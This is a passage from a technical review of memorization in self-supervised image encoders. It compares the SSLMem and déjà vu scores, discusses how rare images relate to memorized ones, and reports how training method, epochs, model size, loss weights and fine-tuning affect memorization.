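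An obvious explanation is that $f$ happened to be the better encoder. Meehan and colleagues guard against this in the déjà vu test by swapping the roles of their two models and averaging the results. But the other means do not support this explanation. Write $f_{\text{in}}$ for the average alignment loss of $f$ on pictures it trained on and $f_{\text{out}}$ for its loss on other pictures, and do the same for $g$. If the four sets contain similar pictures, then

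$$\underbrace{(g_{\text{out}}-f_{\text{in}})}_{\text{candidate}}+\underbrace{(g_{\text{in}}-f_{\text{out}})}_{\text{independent}}=\underbrace{(g_{\text{in}}-f_{\text{in}})}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{(g_{\text{out}}-f_{\text{out}})}_{\text{extra}}$$

The left side is 0.307 − 0.312 = −0.005, and the right side is −0.001 + 0.100 ≈ 0.1. If $f$ were better at aligning new images, the candidate and independent means should not be so nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

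The extra pictures must therefore differ from the others in some way. They come from the test set, which may differ slightly from the training set, though it is not clear why this would favour $f$. The normalization could also be responsible. If Wang and colleagues divided each set's differences by that set's own range, a small difference would look larger in a set with a narrow range.

Whatever the cause, a mean of 0.100 is possible without memorization, so a score of 0.1 for a single image is not good evidence that the encoder memorized it. The candidate mean is still about 0.2 higher, which is strong evidence that these encoders memorize.

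### Memorization after accuracy levels off

Wang and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. The training loss and linear-probe accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs, but the mean score kept rising, both for all candidates and for the highest-scoring 10%. Meehan and colleagues found the same pattern with the déjà vu score for VICReg. The two tests measure different things, so their agreement makes it more likely that long training itself increases memorization.

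Over the last few hundred epochs, loss and accuracy seem to change very little, yet the encoder continues to align its training images better than an encoder that did not train on them. A developer who tracks only loss and accuracy would miss this difference.

### What the score gains and loses

SSLMem requires no labels, bounding boxes or public set, so researchers can use it on medical scans or other images without a single main object. It also doesn't depend on cropping. For a SimCLR encoder, Wang and colleagues measured a mean score of 0.339 with the views used in training, 0.321 with random noise and 0.308 with 90-degree rotations. SSLMem applies to the backbone that people use, and a later version, LayerMem, applies to individual layers.

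SSLMem requires a second encoder, so it does not work for a released encoder whose training nobody else can repeat. Kokhlikyan and colleagues could replace the reference encoder with an ordinary classifier because their test compares predictions about an object. SSLMem compares distances between representations, which a classifier's predictions cannot replace. EncoderMI and PartCrop can test a released encoder, but they don't measure how much of an image's alignment comes from the encoder having trained on it.

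SSLMem's bigger limitation is that it does not show what the encoder retained. If training on a photograph of a black swan brings the representations of its views closer together, the encoder may have linked the water to the swan, or it may only have learned to ignore changes of tint in that photograph. Either would raise the score, but only the first would let someone identify the bird from the water.

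The score can also be low when the encoder has stored a revealing link between one view and the others. If one of ten views shows only water, that view appears in 9 of the 45 pairs, so moving it 0.10 closer to each of the other nine reduces the average distance by only 0.02. The déjà vu test would use the water crop alone and could detect the link easily. This may be one reason the two scores do not rank training methods in the same order.

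## How memorized images differ from rare images

Researchers can use memorization scores to study what the most memorized training images have in common. Using SSLMem, Wang and colleagues found that unusual images score higher than standard ones. Using the déjà vu test, Meehan and colleagues found that some of the most memorized crops show only plain water or a blurred background. These results are compatible because being rare, being hard for any encoder, and being memorized are separate properties, even though they often occur together.

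### Rare, poorly handled and memorized

An image is rare if few others in the data distribution resemble it. This depends only on the data, not on any encoder. An image is poorly handled if encoders do badly on it whether or not they trained on it, for example by placing its views far apart. An encoder has memorized an image if it reveals something about the image that encoders trained without that image do not.

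Detecting memorization therefore takes two models, and each of them can do well or badly on a training image of the target model.

| | Reference model does well | Reference model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model does well** | Common images, and rare images that are easy anyway | Memorized images |
| **Target model does badly** | Few images, mostly by chance | Images that both models handle poorly |

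An encoder "doing well" on an image can mean that its output can be used to name a hidden object, the test that defines the four déjà vu categories, or that it places the image's views close together, as in SSLMem.

Rare images can appear anywhere in the table. A close-up of purple velvet may be the only one in a training set, but any two crops of it look alike, so both models align them. A diving helmet on a kitchen table is also rare, but perhaps only a model that trained on it aligns its views. Both models may fail to align views of a collage of torn posters. Common-looking images can also be memorized, such as the black swan on plain water.

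The borders between the cells are imprecise. Wang and colleagues set no cutoff for SSLMem because any value would be arbitrary, and they treat memorization as a matter of degree. A different reference encoder would also move many pictures from one column to the other. In tests by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, the sets of pictures that different reference encoders got right overlapped by only about 40%.

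### An example with three images

Suppose encoder $f$ was trained on three photographs and encoder $g$ was trained on none of them. Both produce representations of length 1, so the distance between the representations of two views ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows invented average distances.

| Photograph | Distance in $f$ | Distance in $g$ | Difference ($g-f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa (common) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
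| Diving helmet on a kitchen table (rare) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Collage of torn posters (rare) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

Someone who has only $f$ can tell that the views of the helmet and the collage are three times as far apart as those of the cat. This suggests that both pictures are unusual, but not that $f$ memorized one of them. The differences distinguish the helmet from the collage, because training on the helmet brought its views much closer together, while training on the collage changed almost nothing. The collage is rare and $f$ handles it poorly, but it is no more memorized than the cat.

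The distance in $g$ alone would not be enough either. The helmet's distance of 0.95 shows that an encoder does badly on the helmet without training on it, but not that training on it helped. If the distance in $f$ were 0.93, both encoders would handle the helmet poorly.

Poor alignment can even be a misleading sign of memorization, because an image's alignment can improve as the encoder memorizes it. Suppose longer training reduced the helmet's distance in $f$ to 0.25. Judged by $f$ alone, the helmet would then look almost as ordinary as the cat, although the difference would have doubled to 0.70. Good alignment is no sign of memorization either because, as Wang and colleagues explain, an image may be easy to learn or similar to others that $g$ trained on.

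### Why rare images are often memorized

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect high memorization scores for rare images. The views of an ordinary image overlap with those of other training images, so even an encoder that did not train on that image has to keep its views fairly close together. If an image's views overlap with no others, training on the other images does not limit how far apart that encoder can place them. The distance between the views should therefore be larger on average, and so should the memorization score.

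The encoder may still do well without a limit, because it may have learned to ignore tint and position in general, and so align even a new kind of picture. The argument also assumes that training succeeds on every picture, which rules out cases like the collage. It explains why a rare image that the target model handles well is likely to be memorized, but not why the target model would handle it well.

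To illustrate the argument, Wang and colleagues made artificial data with two clusters of points and one outlier for each. They trained one small encoder with the outliers and another without them. The first had low alignment loss around the outliers, while the second had low loss only around the clusters.

Their evidence from real images consists of handwritten threes and sixes and photographs of cars and ships, sorted by their memorization scores in masked autoencoders. The more memorized pictures look less typical. This was judged by eye on only four categories, without a separate measure of rarity, so it does not show how strong the link between memorization and rarity is.

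Experiments in which researchers create the unusual examples are more informative. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The researchers gave wrong captions to 500 of 5,000 picture-caption pairs. They scored each pair by comparing how well a model matched the picture to its caption when trained with that pair and when trained without it. The wrongly captioned pairs averaged 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the others. When all the captions were correct, the average was 0.438, so the wrong captions appear to have caused the increase. However, the experiment made the pairings unusual rather than the pictures, and an image encoder trained without captions is never trained on such pairs.

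*From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports an experiment on diffusion models that directly varied the rarity of images. Researchers trained models in pairs and added between one and many copies of an image to the training data of one model in each pair. The least typical images were detectable as memorized after a single copy, while more typical images needed more copies. The other model in each pair had not trained on the image, so the effect must come from training rather than the image itself.

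The same experiment shows that a model can memorize a rare image without reproducing it in its output, because the image can still be too improbable for the model to generate. Among 100,000 generated samples, near-copies of an added image began to appear only when the training data contained about eight copies of it, however rare the image was.

Rare images may also move from one cell of the table to another during training. According to *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* (2026), autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and several other kinds of unsupervised model tend to fit common examples before outliers. If image encoders behave similarly, they handle rare images poorly at first and memorize them only later, if at all. This would help explain why SSLMem scores keep rising after accuracy levels off, but confirming it would require tracking individual images through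 training.

### The long tail

Feldman argues that memorizing rare examples can be useful because natural data has a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Images of swans on lakes are common, for instance, but images of swans in snow, at night or from below are each rare. A large training set contains many kinds that appear only once. Some of these will appear again in new data and others almost never will, but a single example isn't enough to tell which.

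A calculation shows why this favours memorization. Let the training set contain $n$ images. A kind that makes up a share $p$ of the distribution appears in it exactly once with probability

$$np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For large $n$, this is about 0.37 if $p=1/n$ and about 0.0099 if $p=1/(100n)$. Suppose the tail has 1,000 kinds with the higher frequency and 100,000 with the lower.

| Frequency of each kind | Number of kinds | Kinds that appear exactly once | Expected images of those kinds among $n$ new ones |
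|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 1,000 | 368 | 368 |
| $1/(100n)$ | 100,000 | 990 | 10 |

Memorizing is almost useless for 990 of the 1,358 kinds of image that appear once, but a learner has no way to pick out the 368 that are worth memorizing. Ignoring all 1,358 risks errors on about 378 new images, so its best option is to memorize them all. Feldman proved that, for data with a long tail, a learner has to fit such examples to get close to the lowest possible error.

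The tail also contains errors. *APEX* (2026), reviewing earlier work on classifiers, notes that the tail mixes valid but unusual examples with noise, and that the two behave differently during training. Memorizing a photograph of a swan in snow may help with a similar photograph later, but there is no such benefit from memorizing a wrong label. A high memorization score does not show which kind of example was memorized.

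Wang and colleagues extend the account to encoders. Let $x$ be an unusual training image whose views the encoder $f$ keeps within distance $c$ of each other, and let $z$ be a new image that differs from some view of $x$ by at most $\beta$. Suppose also that a change of a given size in the input changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(f(x),f(z)) \le L\beta + c$$

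The new image's representation is therefore close to the memorized image's, so a simple classifier can give both images the same label. If $f$ has not memorized $x$, nothing guarantees that $c$ is small. It is unclear how useful the bound is in practice, because $L$ can be large in a deep network and two photographs of the same kind of scene can differ in almost every pixel.

Whether an image counts as rare depends on the rest of the training set. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed the training examples most exposed to membership tests and retrained their classifiers. Other examples that had previously been safe became exposed. One possible reason is that removing an example can make similar ones rarer. If a training set contains two photographs of swans in snow and someone deletes one, the other becomes the only example of its kind. A list of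 memorized images is therefore valid only for the training set that produced it, and a model retrained without those images may memorize others.

### Measuring rarity

Testing how closely memorization follows rarity requires a separate measure of rarity. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) compared five measures on classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

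| Measure | Procedure | Sign that an image is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | Find the smallest change to the image that changes its predicted label | A small change is enough |
| Holdout retraining | Train on a set with the image, then continue training on other images only | The output for the image changes a lot |
| Ensemble agreement | Train classifiers of various sizes on different subsets of the data | Their predictions differ |
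| Confidence | Average the highest probability that each of these classifiers assigns to any label | The average is low |
| Private training | Train classifiers with different strengths of differential privacy, which adds noise to training | Only classifiers with weak privacy label the image correctly |

The five measures were strongly correlated and broadly matched human judgement. Carlini and colleagues showed 400 people sets of nine images from the same category and asked them to pick the most or least representative one. In a side study, 50 people saw the same sets, and 80% agreed on the worst image but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% for random choices. People are evidently much better at spotting an unusual picture than a typical one, which gives some support to the judgements about SSLMem made by eye.

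Cases where the measures disagree are more useful for finding memorized images. One item in the clothing data looks like a dress but has the label "shirt". The classifiers label it "shirt" with high confidence, but slightly altering the image changes the prediction, and classifiers trained with strong privacy protection get it wrong. Carlini and colleagues call such images "memorized exceptions", because a classifier could hardly be so confident about them without memorizing them. This inference is plausible, but training classifiers with and without each image would test it more directly.

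These measures don't transfer easily to self-supervised encoders. Carlini and colleagues found a handwritten 9 mislabelled as a 3. The image is very unusual for a 3 but may be a normal 9, and when an encoder is trained without labels, nothing marks it as an exception. They suggest that holdout retraining and private training might work without labels. But holdout retraining partly measures memorization itself, because it records how much a model's output changes after the model stops training on the image.

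All five measures also estimate rarity from how well models perform. The close-up of purple velvet would count as well represented if every classifier labelled it correctly, even if the dataset contained no similar picture. Counting similar pictures in the dataset would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "rare", although researchers would still have to decide what makes two pictures similar.

### Do different models memorize the same images?

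If memorization depended only on how rare an image is, every model trained on the same data should memorize the same images. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by SSLMem score in four self-supervised encoders and two ResNet50 classifiers. They removed each classifier's final layer to score its representations the same way.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of picture pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

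| Models compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| DINO with a vision transformer and DINO with a ResNet | 0.258 | 63% |
| DINO and SimCLR, both with a ResNet | 0.255 | 63% |
| MAE and DINO, both with a vision transformer | 0.235 | 62% |
| Self-supervised encoders that share neither method nor architecture | 0.207–0.218 | 60–61% |
| A self-supervised encoder and a classifier | 0.074–0.112 | 54–56% |
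| Classifiers trained for 10 and 100 epochs | 0.131 | 57% |

The self-supervised encoders' rankings agree more with each other than with the classifiers' rankings, and slightly more when the encoders share a method or architecture, but agreement is low in every case. Even the two most similar rankings put 37% of image pairs in opposite orders, so either rarity can explain only part of what an encoder memorizes or the scores for individual images are very noisy.

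The last row suggests that noise affects the rankings. The two classifiers have the same architecture and learned from the same labels, yet their rankings agree less than those of any two self-supervised encoders. Comparing two training runs with identical settings would show how much agreement is possible. Without that comparison, a tau of 0.25 could mean either that two methods memorize largely different images or that they memorize much the same images and the scores are unreliable.

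Wang and colleagues' p-values are also puzzling. With 5,000 pictures, a tau of 0.235 should give a p-value below $10^{-100}$, but they report about $2\times10^{-9}$. They may have used fewer pictures in the significance tests. Either way, the correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Self-supervised encoders and classifiers should memorize somewhat different images, because only classifiers have labels to memorize. If a picture of an ordinary ship is labeled "automobile", a classifier can fit it only as an exception. A self-supervised encoder receives only the picture, which resembles many others.

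Which pictures rank as most memorized also depends on the score. Wang and colleagues applied both SSLMem and Feldman's label-based score to the same pair of classifiers, one trained with 5,000 candidate pictures and one without. The two scores shared 5 of their top 10 pictures and 88 of their top 200. Two random selections of 200 would share about 8, so the scores measure something related, but more than half of the pictures in each top 200 are missing from the other.

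### How an ordinary crop can be memorized

The most memorized crops in the déjà vu examples, such as the patch of water beside a dam, don't look like outliers. This is partly because an image whose crop reveals the object is usually classed as correlated rather than memorized. The memorized group therefore consists mainly of images whose crops reveal little about the object, and such crops tend to look ordinary.

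In a memorized image, the combination of crop and object is rare, even if each is common on its own. Suppose a training set has many pictures of dams, but of the 10,000 pictures that contain a patch of plain water, only 20 (0.2%) show a dam. If a water patch from one of those 20 has ripples and light similar only to patches from pictures of boats or turtles, no other image supports linking it to a dam. An encoder that places the patch among dams probably learned the link from that one photograph.

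The photograph as a whole may be typical of dams. If the models received the whole picture, both would probably place it near other dams, so it would belong with the common images in the table. If they receive only the water, the reference model fails and the picture belongs with the memorized ones. Whether an image counts as memorized thus depends on which part of it the models receive, even though its rarity doesn't change.

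The categories with the strongest effects are not rare in ImageNet either, which has about 1,300 training pictures per category. They include dams, yellow garden spiders, basketballs, bobsleds, train stations and tench (a fish). Meehan and colleagues left the last four out of their illustrations because the pictures often show human faces.

Some images memorized in the déjà vu sense may still be outliers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues looked at the five images that the released VICReg encoder memorized most and suggested that some might be unlike the rest of ImageNet. Five images are too few to establish a pattern, and Meehan and colleagues leave open which images are most at risk. Researchers could test whether rare images are more at risk by measuring how rare each whole image is and comparing the memorized group with the unassociated group, whose crops also reveal little to the reference model.

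### Comparing neighbours across several encoders

With only one target and one reference model, chance differences between training runs can look like memorization. Training several encoders would help, but their representations cannot be compared directly. Two encoders may organize images in the same way but in different coordinates, for example with one representation rotated relative to the other.

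Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, avoid this problem by comparing an image's neighbours. They train ten encoders that differ only in their random seeds and draw 5,000 reference images from the training data. For each encoder $i$, they find the set $N_i(x)$ of the 100 reference images closest to image $x$. They then calculate the neighbourhood consistency of $x$:

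$$\mathrm{NC}(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Sim}\left(N_i(x),N_j(x)\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of encoders, and Sim can be the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 100 share 50 images, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Ten encoders form 45 pairs, so the highest possible consistency is 45/100, or 0.45.

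Park and colleagues used this consistency measure to predict how reliable an image's representations are, meaning how well simple classifiers built on them perform for that image. In tests with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo encoders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rankings by consistency and by reliability had a Kendall's tau between 0.17 and 0.42. Rankings by how much the raw representations varied matched reliability much less closely, with a tau between −0.20 and 0.14.

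They also prove, under certain assumptions, that an image with no consistent neighbours must have at least one of two problems. Either it is far from all the reference images in every encoder, which resembles rarity, or classifiers built on different encoders disagree about it, which resembles poor handling. Neither problem indicates memorization, because the images they tested were new to all ten encoders.

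One could adapt the method by training half of the encoders with an image and half without it. The neighbours should be consistent within both groups for a common image, and inconsistent within both for an outlier that every encoder handles poorly. For the crop of water beside the dam, the encoders trained on the photograph should mostly find dams, while the others should find a mix of boats, turtles and submarines that varies between encoders. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used neighbours in this way to separate memorized images from outliers.

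Such a test would miss some memorized images. An encoder could place all the views of a rare image close together but far from every other image. The image's nearest neighbours would then be largely arbitrary and could differ between encoders, so it would look like a poorly handled outlier. SSLMem would detect that the views had moved together, because it measures only the distances between them.

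Training ten encoders takes a lot of compute, so Park and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the parameters of a single encoder to make slightly different copies. This works for estimating reliability, but the copies cannot replace a reference model in a memorization test. If the original encoder trained on the image, so did every copy in effect, and none of them shows what an encoder would have learned without that image.

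## Which training methods and settings memorize more

Encoders trained on the same kind of pictures can differ greatly in how much they memorize, and rarity cannot explain this because it is a property of the data. The training loss and settings such as the number of epochs both affect memorization. How much the loss matters is less clear, because the two main studies disagree about which methods memorize most.

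### Déjà vu scores for six training methods

Meehan and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks for 1,000 epochs with five self-supervised methods, and another network with labels. The table gives each network's déjà vu score for the most confident 20% of guesses, and the accuracy of linear probes on its backbone and on its projector.

| Training method | Déjà vu score | Probe on backbone (%) | Probe on projector (%) |
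|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| Training with labels | 8.9 | 61.1 | 55.3 |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1 | 44.2 |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7 | 26.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 54.4 | 33.7 |
| VICReg | 33.2 | 55.2 | 40.3 |

The SimCLR and Barlow Twins backbones are almost equally accurate, but the memorization score for Barlow Twins is three times as high. The order at the top of the table is less certain because BYOL and the classifier are only 0.9 points apart and each score is an average of two tests.

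DINO's score may understate how much it memorizes. The test can reveal a stored link only if the crop's embedding is close to the object's and the embeddings of similar objects are close to one another. DINO's projector seems to be poor at placing similar objects close together, since a probe on it identifies only 26.3% of objects even in whole pictures. But the figure for Barlow Twins is just 33.7%, so this weakness probably doesn't explain why Barlow Twins scores twice as high as DINO.

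Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found low scores for DINO, but their result is not fully independent confirmation, because three of the five researchers worked on the original study by Meehan and colleagues and the team reused its code. However, DINO also scored lowest among the released encoders, which were trained with their developers' settings, so the way Meehan and colleagues trained it is probably not the only reason for its low score.

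### A second study finds almost no gap

Wang and colleagues measured both SSLMem and déjà vu memorization for three methods, and found almost no difference between VICReg and DINO.

| Method | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Déjà vu, CIFAR-10 (%) | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà vu, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.307 | 27.4 | 0.271 | 21.3 |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5 | 0.309 | 20.1 |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2 | 0.311 | 20.6 |

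The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Meehan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures per encoder | 300,000 in the main tests | About 90,000 |
| Epochs | 1,000 | 300 |
| Backbone | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer for MAE and DINO |
| Déjà vu result | Accuracy gap for the most confident 20% | Share of pictures counted as memorized |

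The number of pictures is an unlikely explanation, because VICReg's score barely changed between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures in the first study. Training length is more plausible, because VICReg's score in that study was still under 10% after 250 epochs, so 300 epochs of training may have been too few for VICReg to pull ahead.

The definition of the déjà vu score probably matters too. In a hypothetical example, two encoders each lead to the right label for 350 of 1,000 crops, and their reference models do so for 200, so both encoders beat their references by 15 percentage points overall. But if, among their 200 most confident guesses, the first encoder gets 150 right, the second gets 100, and each reference gets 90, the encoders' déjà vu scores at the 20% level are 30 and 5. A method can therefore score higher without memorizing more images, because its confident guesses are more reliable.

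The test itself may also have differed, since Wang and colleagues' description of the déjà vu test doesn't mention the reference model. If they ran the test without it, their figures include every picture whose object can be guessed from the background alone. The share of such pictures depends mostly on the dataset, which would explain why three very different methods all scored between 20% and 21.3% on ImageNet.

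Measuring a different layer could reverse the order of some methods. VICReg's high score was measured at its projector. Meehan and colleagues found much more memorization in SimCLR's backbone than in VICReg's. Wang and colleagues calculate SSLMem from the backbone but do not specify a layer for their déjà vu figures.

Running both forms of the déjà vu test on the same VICReg and DINO encoders would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of score, but nobody has done this. Until someone does, the large gap between these methods is best treated as a result about their projectors after long training.

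### Where the two scores disagree

MAE has the highest déjà vu figures in the second study but the lowest SSLMem scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that masking is responsible. Filling in hidden patches trains the encoder to link a fragment of background to the object next to it, which is what the déjà vu test measures.

The explanation is reasonable, but they overstate the difference when they call MAE's déjà vu figures "much higher". On ImageNet, MAE's figure is only 0.7 points above VICReg's, which has a standard deviation of 1.1 across runs. MAE's lower SSLMem score is the clearer result.

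Masking may well explain that lower score. When Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with masking as the only augmentation, its SSLMem score was 0.288, compared with 0.322 for cropping alone. But MAE's score rose from 0.283 with half of each image masked to 0.307 with 75% masked, then fell to 0.249 with 90% masked. If Wang and colleagues' explanation of the déjà vu figures is right, those figures should rise as MAE masks more of each image, but the team reports only SSLMem scores for these encoders.

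The two scores also give different results for training with labels. In the first study, the classifier had a lower déjà vu score than DINO. On SSLMem, the order depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The networks below are all ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Epochs | SSLMem | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 10 | 0.327 | 75.2 |
| With labels | 100 | 0.398 | 90.1 |
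| DINO | 100 | 0.314 | 69.1 |
| DINO | 300 | 0.327 | 75.4 |

The classifier memorizes more than DINO when both train for 100 epochs, but their SSLMem scores are the same when their accuracy is equal. Wang and colleagues attribute the classifier's high score to its many passes over the data, but DINO made just as many in the 100-epoch comparison. A better explanation may be that a classifier has to give every view of a picture the same label, which draws the views' representations together. That raises SSLMem even if a crop of plain background still reveals nothing about the object.

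### Number of epochs

Training length has one of the largest effects on the déjà vu score. VICReg's score rose from under 10% at 250 epochs to over 30% at 1,000.

Meehan and colleagues tested copies of each encoder saved at 50, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 epochs, so all copies of an encoder share the same data, network, loss and random start. But a copy saved at epoch 250 of a 1,000-epoch run differs from an encoder from a complete 250-epoch run, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The encoder from the complete short run could score higher or lower than the saved copy.

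SSLMem also rises with training, but only slightly for DINO in the table above, from 0.314 at 100 epochs to 0.327 at 300. The two results are hard to compare because the methods, data and training lengths all differ.

### Number of training pictures

Meehan and colleagues found almost the same déjà vu score for VICReg at every training set size from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, although one would expect an encoder to memorize less of each picture as its training set grows.

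Every encoder trained for 1,000 epochs, so each picture was used equally often, but encoders with more pictures trained for longer. With 1,024 pictures per batch, 1,000 epochs take about 98,000 updates of the network for 100,000 pictures and about 488,000 for 500,000. The result shows that adding pictures does not reduce memorization if the encoder also trains five times as long.

If a developer's budget is fixed at 98,000 updates, an encoder can use each of 500,000 pictures only about 200 times. Memorization would probably be much lower in this case, since VICReg scored under 10% after 250 epochs on 300,000 pictures. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

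The larger training sets also overlap. Only pictures with bounding boxes are unique to one model, and Meehan and colleagues filled the rest of each set from a common pool of 324,600 pictures. By their figures, two sets of 500,000 must share at least 219,000 pictures. The test is still valid because it never uses the shared pictures, but the target and reference models differ less in their training than with smaller sets.

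Kokhlikyan and colleagues found lower scores for released encoders, which trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. These scores do not necessarily contradict the flat result, because the comparison holds only the training method and the dataset fixed. The training recipe may differ, and only the released encoders trained on the public set.

Both findings could be correct if memorization starts to fall only beyond 500,000 pictures. But a fivefold increase had almost no effect, so a further increase of about two and a half times probably wouldn't have a large one. Differences in the training recipe or the public set are at least as likely to explain the lower scores. Researchers could test this by leaving out the public set and training on the other 781,000 pictures with the same recipe as before.

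Wang and colleagues partly attribute their higher scores on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, for both measures, to the smaller training set. But the two datasets differ in almost every other way, including the size and content of the pictures. They say the encoders had the same number of parameters on both datasets, but elsewhere they describe a tiny vision transformer for CIFAR-10 and a much larger one for ImageNet. The number of categories may also matter, because neighbours' labels are more likely to agree when there are only 10 categories instead of 1,000.

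### Model size

Larger models memorize more on both scores. With VICReg, Meehan and colleagues found lower déjà vu scores for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 than for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which gave similar results. Vision transformers showed the same trend, though less strongly.

For SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report SSLMem scores of 0.315 with a ResNet-18, 0.339 with a ResNet-50 and 0.350 with a wider ResNet-50. The kind of network matters less than its size. DINO encoders trained on ImageNet scored 0.311 with a ResNet-50 and 0.309 with a vision transformer, a difference well within the variation between runs.

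### Loss weights and temperature

Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg encoders on 100,000 images, varying the weight on the invariance term (25 by default) and keeping the other two weights fixed. Memorization peaked near the default and fell sharply outside a narrow range of values. Raising the weight above 25 reduced memorization considerably and hardly changed linear-probe accuracy.

Pushing views together more strongly can reduce memorization, possibly because linking a crop to an object depends on a balance between the loss terms. The invariance term has to pull the crop towards the object, while the variance and covariance terms have to keep different pictures apart. If the invariance weight is very low, the pull is too weak. If it is very high, the terms that separate pictures have little influence, and the loss penalizes a vague "water animal" embedding less. Memorization would then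 be highest at intermediate weights, as it was in the experiments, which did not test this explanation.

SimCLR has a similar setting called the temperature, $\tau$. For two views of a picture with embeddings $z$ and $z'$, its loss is

$$\ell(z,z') = -\log\frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum covers $z'$ and the views of all the other pictures in the batch. A low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity, so the loss depends mainly on the few other pictures that look most like this one. Meehan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.15 in their main tests. When they varied it, memorization was again high only within a narrow range, and probe accuracy changed little.

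These results weaken any ranking of the losses themselves, because the ranking partly reflects default settings, which developers chose for accuracy without considering memorization. VICReg's score of 33.2, for example, comes from a setting near its peak, and a different weight would give a much lower score at about the same accuracy.

### Fine-tuning

Developers often continue training a finished encoder on a labelled task, which is called fine-tuning. Meehan and colleagues took a VICReg encoder trained for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it for 20 more to classify the same pictures. The déjà vu score fell significantly at first, while accuracy on new pictures rose. After about five epochs the score began to rise again, and by the end it had almost returned to its original value.

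A developer who stopped fine-tuning after a few epochs would therefore get a more accurate encoder that reveals less. But the encoder may still hold the stored links despite the early fall, because fine-tuning may only have rearranged the embeddings so that the neighbour vote no longer detects them.

The later rise may have occurred because the old links became detectable again, or because the network learned new links between the background crops and the labels used in fine-tuning. Training with labels for 20 epochs probably did not cause the whole rise, because the classifier trained only with labels scored just 8.9 after 1,000 epochs. Fine-tuning on different pictures would separate the two causes, because the network would not be trained on labels for the tested pictures. It would also be closer to how people use a released encoder.

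### Why the linear-probe gap gives no warning

VICReg's déjà vu score tripled while the linear probe's train-test gap barely moved. Meehan and colleagues describe the gap's overall trend as downward, so a developer who checked only the gap would have missed the increase in memorization.

The main reason is that the probe receives whole pictures. Suppose an encoder has stored a link between background and object for 100 of its 1,000 training pictures. Because the object is visible, a probe might identify it correctly in 75 of those 100 without the link. The link can then correct at most 25 answers, which raises training accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. If only the background is visible, a model without the link might be right for 15 of the 100, so the link could correct up to 85 answers and raise accuracy by up to 8.5 points.

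The gap also partly measures overfitting by the probe. A probe with 1,000 categories has about 2 million weights on the backbone and 8 million on VICReg's projector, enough to fit many peculiarities of 100,000 labelled pictures but fewer of 500,000. This alone could explain why the gap fell by more than half as the training set grew while the déjà vu score stayed flat.

Accuracy on new pictures is no better as a warning of memorization, since it hardly changed when the invariance weight or the temperature was varied. To find out whether a setting increases memorization, a developer has to measure memorization directly, against a baseline for what could be inferred from an encoder that wasn't trained on the pictures.

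### Why the losses might differ

Meehan and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why memorization is so strong in some settings and not in others, and they leave BYOL's low score for future work. Kokhlikyan and colleagues confirm part of the ranking but do not explain it either.

VICReg and Barlow Twins, which have by far the highest scores, both require the entries of a wide embedding to vary independently, and this may be why they memorize more. An encoder needs many distinct features to fill 8,192 uncorrelated entries. If it runs out of features that many pictures share, it could fill the remaining entries with details of individual pictures, though this is conjecture. Keeping pictures apart does not seem to be enough to produce a high score, because SimCLR does that too and scores only 10.0.

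VICReg and SimCLR also differed in more than their loss. Meehan and colleagues gave VICReg a projector with three layers and 8,192 outputs, and SimCLR one with two layers and 256 outputs. The classifier had the same projector as VICReg and scored only 8.9, so a wide projector does not cause strong memorization on its own. It could still contribute when combined with a loss that decorrelates its outputs. Training VICReg with a 256-output projector and SimCLR with an 8,192-output one would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

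Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Captured by Captions*, training CLIP and DINO on the same captioned photographs with the same image-encoder architecture. CLIP's image encoder had a lower SSLMem score than DINO's. They note that self-supervised encoders can memorize unusual pictures, and that CLIP can also memorize an ordinary picture if its caption is unusual or wrong. Training with captions may therefore change which pictures an encoder memorizes as well as how strongly it memorizes them, but an average score measures only the strength.

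## Where in the network the information is held

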